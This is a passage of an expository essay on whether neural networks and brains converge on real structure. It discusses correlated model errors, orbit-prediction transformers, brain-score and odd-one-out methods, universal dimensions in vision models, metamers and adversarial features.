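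Something similar holds for numerical estimates. If n estimates are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, their average is as good as the average of

n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical guesses. Thirty of their guesses are then worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of further guesses could raise this above 1.7. Errors in the reference answers explained little of the correlation.

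Newer and stronger models still share errors. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on about 90 per cent. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models as judges of other models' answers. The judges' errors correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, so using judges from different companies added almost no independence. Adding weaker models helped more.

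People share misconceptions too, but perhaps fewer than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared how models from three companies forecast 568 events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because any two good forecasters will both miss badly when something unlikely happens, but that applies to people as well.

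A realist can point out that shared errors may become rarer even while making up a larger share of all errors. Suppose two weak models both miss 30 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong models both miss 5 per cent and give the same wrong answer on four fifths of those. The weak pair shares a false answer on 15 per cent of all questions, and the strong pair on only 4 per cent. An answer the strong models agree on is still more likely to be true than one the weak models agree on. Peirce could also dismiss a shared mistake that further inquiry would correct.

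This reply depends on knowing the correct answers. When we know them, we can see that accuracy and agreement rise together and estimate how strongly agreement indicates truth. But the claim that networks reveal the structure of reality matters most when we don't know the answers, and then we can't tell whether networks that agree have made a discovery or the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared even some mistakes that each model was confident about, though it examined only 46 questions in common.

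### Good predictions without the law of gravity

A model can also be right in every prediction it was built to make and still lack the structure that explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

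Kepler could also predict orbits. Newton's advance was a law of force that applied to other problems as well:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the transformer had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force and then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

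Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules of thumb. The test may be a little unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. The transformer could therefore learn very little about mass from orbits, yet the formula for force requires it. But this doesn't explain why the formula should lose its dependence on distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original experiment encoded positions. The experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random vector, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu's team used plain coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They also simplified the physics by giving every sun the same mass and leaving out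 the planet's mass.

What their networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100, a network represented the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the pattern reversed, and the R² for the force was about 0.999. Liu and colleagues call these the Keplerian and Newtonian models. The Keplerian model predicted distant positions better because it is less sensitive to small errors.

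In the orbit study, the Keplerian network seems to be evidence that the training task was too narrow, rather than evidence against realism. A single planet around a fixed sun does move in an ellipse, so the network had found something true that Newton's theory would preserve as a special case, and its task required nothing more. Newton also had to account for the tides and the Moon, which ellipses don't help explain. If Huh and colleagues are right about the pressure from many tasks, training on falling bodies, tides and planets that disturb one another should favour forces over ellipses.

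The result still weakens the inference from successful prediction to correct structure. More accurate prediction favoured the ellipse. Liu's team obtained the deeper description, the force, by letting the network see only a little of the past, and they chose that restriction because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The original transformer is a bigger problem, since its rules of thumb don't seem to be a special case of anything more general.

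Vafa's team found a similar shortcut in several network designs. They trained five types of network on move lists from the board game Othello, and the networks nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers then trained them on new tasks that depended on the position of the pieces, all five types tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. A similarity score might well count this as convergence, although the networks had the list of legal moves in common, not the board.

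## Do humans track the structure on which networks agree?

The Othello networks treated two boards as alike if both allowed the same next moves, whereas a human player would presumably also notice where the pieces were. Networks can therefore agree on a structure that people don't use. To test whether people share the structure networks agree on, researchers mostly use recordings of brain activity and people's judgements of which things are alike.

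### Predicting a brain from a network

The usual method is to give a brain and a network the same pictures or the same story. For each input x, researchers record the activity b(x) at one site in the brain and take the network's vector f(x). They then find the weights w and the constant c that best predict the activity from the vector:

b(x) ≈ w · f(x) + c

Researchers fit the weights on some of the inputs and test them on the rest. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on the test inputs. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies, 22 of which used this method. A score of 0.7 means that the network accounts for 0.7², or about half, of the variation at that site. A brain's response to the same picture varies each time, so even a perfect model would score below 1 unless researchers corrected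 for this noise.

The method resembles model stitching and has a similar weakness. Fitting the weights gives an advantage to networks with longer vectors, which have more numbers to combine. A good score shows that a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's vector can predict the brain's activity, but the brain may still arrange the inputs quite differently. Some researchers instead use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between inputs in the network with those in the brain, without fitting weights.

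### The odd one out

Researchers can learn which things people treat as alike by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) uses 4.7 million of these choices about pictures of 1,854 objects.

Researchers can give a network the same test by computing the inner product for each pair of pictures, treating the pair with the largest value as the most similar, and counting the remaining picture as the network's choice. If dog is (2, 1), wolf is (2, 0) and car is (0, 2), the inner products are 4 for dog and wolf, 2 for dog and car, and 0 for wolf and car, so the network picks the car. Its score is the share of triplets on which it makes the same choice as a person, which would be one in three for random guessing.

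Researchers can learn little from one choice about why a person made it, since someone who sets the car aside may be thinking of animals, fur or legs. With millions of choices, they can give each object a short list of non-negative numbers, called dimensions, and adjust the numbers until they predict most of the choices. They then try to name what the objects with the highest values on each dimension have in common.

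### Dimensions that networks share with brains

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, studied more than 200,000 dimensions of image networks, where a dimension is one of the independent directions along which a layer's vectors vary. They measured each dimension's universality, meaning how well other networks could predict it, and also how well the brain activity of eight people could predict it. They used the same 872 photographs for the networks and the people.

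Most dimensions scored close to zero on both universality and brain similarity. A small minority scored high on both, and hardly any were similar to the brain but found in only a few networks. Among networks of different designs, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.65. It fell to 0.40 when Chen and Bonner controlled for the tendency of the vectors to vary most along universal dimensions. When they kept only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each trained network, its RSA score against the brain hardly changed.

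In the late layers, the universal dimensions grouped photographs of people, animals, food and sports. Untrained networks shared dimensions too, such as coarse gradients of brightness, but these were much less similar to the brain. Training therefore seems to produce much of this similarity.

Universality depends on which networks researchers compare. Chen and Bonner point out that if they had trained a set of networks to count red pixels, the count would have scored as universal. Their networks had also learned from similar photographs, although a preliminary test on networks trained separately on objects, faces and places gave much the same result. They leave open why the universal dimensions recur. These dimensions might encode natural images efficiently, or they might correspond to the objects, materials and lighting that produce a scene. Both explanations rely on regularities in images,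 but only the second implies that the networks have learned to represent what is in the scene.

### What recurs across 162 models

A team that includes Martin Hebart, who also worked on the odd-one-out study, asked what such dimensions contain. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, computed a table of similarities among 22,248 photographs for each of 162 vision models. They then broke each table down into 50 dimensions, so that

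similarity(x, y) ≈ w₁(x)·w₁(y) + w₂(x)·w₂(y) + … + w₅₀(x)·w₅₀(y)

where no weight is negative. If two photographs have weights of 0.8 and 0.9 on a dimension for animals and almost nothing on the others, their similarity is about 0.72.

For every two models, they paired off the dimensions, measured how closely each pair matched, and corrected the result by shuffling the photographs, much as in calibration. A dimension's universality is its average score across all the other models. Scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54, which is 64 per cent of the typical score for repeated runs on a single model. Even the most widely shared dimensions were therefore far from identical across models.

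The team then showed people the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension and asked what they had in common. People found no pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Most of the patterns they found in the most universal dimensions involved a kind of object, such as animals or food, and not just a colour or texture. This is some evidence that people share the structure, since a dimension that people can name must correspond to a distinction they can make.

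Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74), and people's odd-one-out choices (r = 0.76). When the team split each model's dimensions in half, the more universal half had a modest advantage, predicting 42 per cent of human choices against 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent by chance.

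Neither accuracy nor size explained which models had more universal dimensions (correlations of −0.04 and 0.08). This is some evidence against Huh and colleagues' expectation that more capable networks share more. Architecture type and training set size had no clear effect either.

Data and training still matter. A network trained only on faces had about half the universality of networks trained on varied objects. Networks trained for one narrow visual task all scored low, but those trained to classify objects or scenes scored higher than the one trained to remove noise. Seven CLIP models that differed only in their training data had unusually similar scores. Mahner and colleagues take this to show that the choice of data made little difference, but it may also mean that the design and objective shared by all seven made a considerable difference. *Human alignment of neural network representations*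 (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that agreement with people's judgements depended much more on training data and objective than on size or design.

### Animals, food and crowns

The macaque data matter because monkeys don't write captions or label photographs. If networks shared only human conventions, their universal dimensions should predict a monkey's brain activity poorly.

Behavioural evidence separates natural categories from conventional ones more clearly. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, reports that monkeys can generalise many visual categories, including the division between animate and inanimate things, but fail on categories that human culture defines. In this respect, they resemble networks trained only on images more than they resemble people. Muttenthaler and colleagues found a similar division in networks, which represented food and animals well but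 not royal or sports-related objects. A crown and a throne belong together because of what people do with them, which a photograph doesn't necessarily show.

People, monkeys and image networks may therefore share a basic classification, to which people add distinctions of their own. This fits a modest realism, because living things really do differ from furniture. But using monkeys removes human influence from only one side of the comparison. People still chose the photographs, and monkeys have eyes much like ours.

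### Language models and listeners

The evidence from language is harder to interpret because language models learn from text that people wrote. López-Cardona and colleagues reasoned that if networks and brains represent the same world, models should predict brain activity better when they are larger or trained on more tasks or modalities. The 25 studies they reviewed generally supported these predictions, although "the evidence is not uniformly positive". Training on several modalities improved prediction most consistently.

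One of the reviewed studies found that brain scores rose with the logarithm of the number of model parameters. But larger models also have longer vectors, which make it easier to fit the weights w. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* that size does help. Another study found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, brought models close to the highest score, and that billions more words added little.

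Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, studied native speakers of English, Chinese and French who had listened to the same story. They fitted a map between a language model and the brains of one group, and the same map predicted brain activity in people who heard the story in another language. So what these brains and models share does not depend on the sounds or grammar of one language. But everyone heard the same story, and all the models had learned from human writing. This is good evidence that meaning is similar across languages, but much weaker evidence that the meaning matches a world independent of us.

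### Where vision models and brains diverge

Some neuroscientists are more interested in how networks differ from the visual brain. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) treats convergence as the default and lists four gaps. One is that networks predict only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a figure that has hardly changed in ten years. Mineault also cites findings that image classifiers with more than about 70 per cent accuracy predict these responses less well.

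*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Schrimpf, 2026) partly supports this. It compares more than 600 models on eight sets of recordings and reports that brain scores rose with computing power and training data, then levelled off for every type of recording. Using more recordings to fit the map between model and brain raised scores the most. Part of the gap may therefore come from a shortage of brain data rather than from differences in how brains and networks organise visual information.

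Closing the gap might not settle the question either. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. The network that predicted orbits without a law of force gives the doubters some support.

Another gap Mineault identifies is geometric. Muzellec and Kar reversed the usual test and found that predicting networks from brains was harder than predicting brains from networks. Mineault concludes that networks represent more dimensions than brains do. Some imbalance would probably arise even if they didn't, because researchers can record every neuron in a network but only a sample of those in a brain.

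This seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner, who could reduce a network to ten dimensions without making it less like the brain. Mineault's explanation is that their method mostly registers the directions in which vectors vary a lot. Suppose a network has ten dimensions that it shares with the brain, each with a variance of 10, and a thousand private ones, each with a variance of 0.01. The shared dimensions account for 100 of the total variance of 110, so they largely determine the distances between inputs, and the RSA score could be high even though 99 per cent of the dimensions are private.

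That can't be the whole explanation, because model-specific dimensions aren't always so weak. Among the 162 vision models, removing a model-specific dimension distorted the table of similarities about as much as removing a universal one.

### The same choice for different reasons

A network can also agree with people about which picture is the odd one out while relying on different features of the pictures. Mahner and colleagues (2024) simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier, and derived 70 dimensions from them, compared with 68 from the human choices. The RSA score between the two was 0.55. Correlations between matched dimensions reached 0.80, but most were lower.

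People's dimensions mostly concerned what a thing is or what it is for, while the network's mostly concerned how it looks or combined appearance with kind or use. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in content. The network's counterpart to the human dimension for animals missed some animals and gave high values to cages and wire mesh, presumably because many photographs show animals behind them. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out using quite different dimensions.

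This fits the later finding that universal dimensions mostly represent kinds of objects. A single network contains many visual dimensions of its own, and comparing it with others filters some of them out. The dimensions that networks share may therefore be closer to human thinking than any one network is.

### Noise that a network takes for a picture

All the comparisons so far used ordinary photographs or stories. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for unusual inputs that a network can't distinguish from ordinary ones. They borrowed the idea from colour vision, where metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look identical.

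The researchers made a metamer for a network by adjusting random noise until one layer responded almost exactly as it did to a particular photograph. The later layers then respond in nearly the same way, so the network gives the same answer for both. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should recognise the object in the altered noise.

When Feather and colleagues generated images to match a network's late-layer responses to natural images, many still looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than guessing. The results were similar for networks that recognise spoken words. Two of the vision networks ranked first and second on a standard list of brain scores at the time, so a high brain score does not mean that a network ignores the same things people do.

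Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too, and did best on those that people found easier. Much of what the test revealed was therefore specific to the network each metamer was made for. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to mislead it, made its metamers more recognisable both to people and to other networks. Feather and colleagues think this training removes some of a network's quirks. People might have similar quirks of their own, but testing this would require much fuller access to a brain than anyone has.

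Metamers need not worry a realist much. Training data seldom include anything like altered noise, so nothing forces networks to represent it the same way, and the realist's claim is about the world the networks did learn from.

### Patterns that networks share and people miss

Predictive patterns in ordinary photographs are harder to dismiss. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed photographs in ways that people could not see but that made a trained classifier put each one in a different class. They then labelled each photograph with that class, so a typical example looked to a person like a picture of a dog labelled "cat".

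They trained new classifiers on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on normal, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 95 per cent after ordinary training. On a simplified version of ImageNet it was 88 per cent, compared with 97. The classifiers could hardly have learned to do this from anything people could see, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also help to identify objects in unaltered photographs.

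In a stricter version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs was still 44 per cent.

Separately trained networks tend to pick up similar patterns, including some that people do not. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures that had been altered to mislead another classifier. The designs that learned best from these pictures were also the ones most often misled by changes made for that classifier.

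Researchers disagree about whether these patterns are real features of the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether we would use such patterns in our own categories if we could recognise them. It also reports that people asked to guess a computer's labels for adversarial images did well above chance on most of them, so there may be no sharp boundary between what networks and people can detect.

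### What people could understand

Structure may be shared by people and networks, shared only among networks, or found in only one network. Whether people could understand a machine's discovery depends on which of these kinds of structure it uses.

If a network's discovery relies only on distinctions that people also make, they should be able to follow it once someone points it out. For example, a network might detect that two familiar kinds of animal often occur together, and a biologist would know what to look for. But training on human-made data could by itself explain why people and networks make the same distinctions. People framed the photographs, wrote the labels and captions, and kept the networks that did well on human tests. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of 162 models favours tasks that people find useful, and that their photographs show everyday objects.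 They also found that further training on human similarity judgements made eight of nine models more universal. People and networks may therefore agree because both represent the world at human scale, or because the networks learned from people.

Structure found in only one network is usually less promising. Explaining why a network classifies a patch of noise as a dog would teach us about that network and probably nothing about dogs. But unusual structure isn't necessarily wrong. Larger versions of DINOv3 were less similar to other networks than smaller versions were, yet they recovered the physics of galaxies at least as well.

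Structure that only networks share matters most for discovery, because it could include regularities that people have missed. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as networks rely on patterns people can't perceive, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since people can't see ultraviolet light but understand it through instruments that detect it and a theory that relates it to visible light. A shared pattern would be much harder to understand if it had no short description, for example if it were a sum of thousands of faint details that meant nothing until all of them were added. People could then check predictions based on it without understanding why they were right.

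They would also have to check that the pattern was more than a shared mistake. Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers on photographs from the same collections as the originals, so the patterns could come from the objects or from how people gathered and processed the pictures. Testing on photographs of the same kinds of objects, taken with different cameras, saved in different file formats and shot in places that nobody chose for their appearance, would help distinguish the two.
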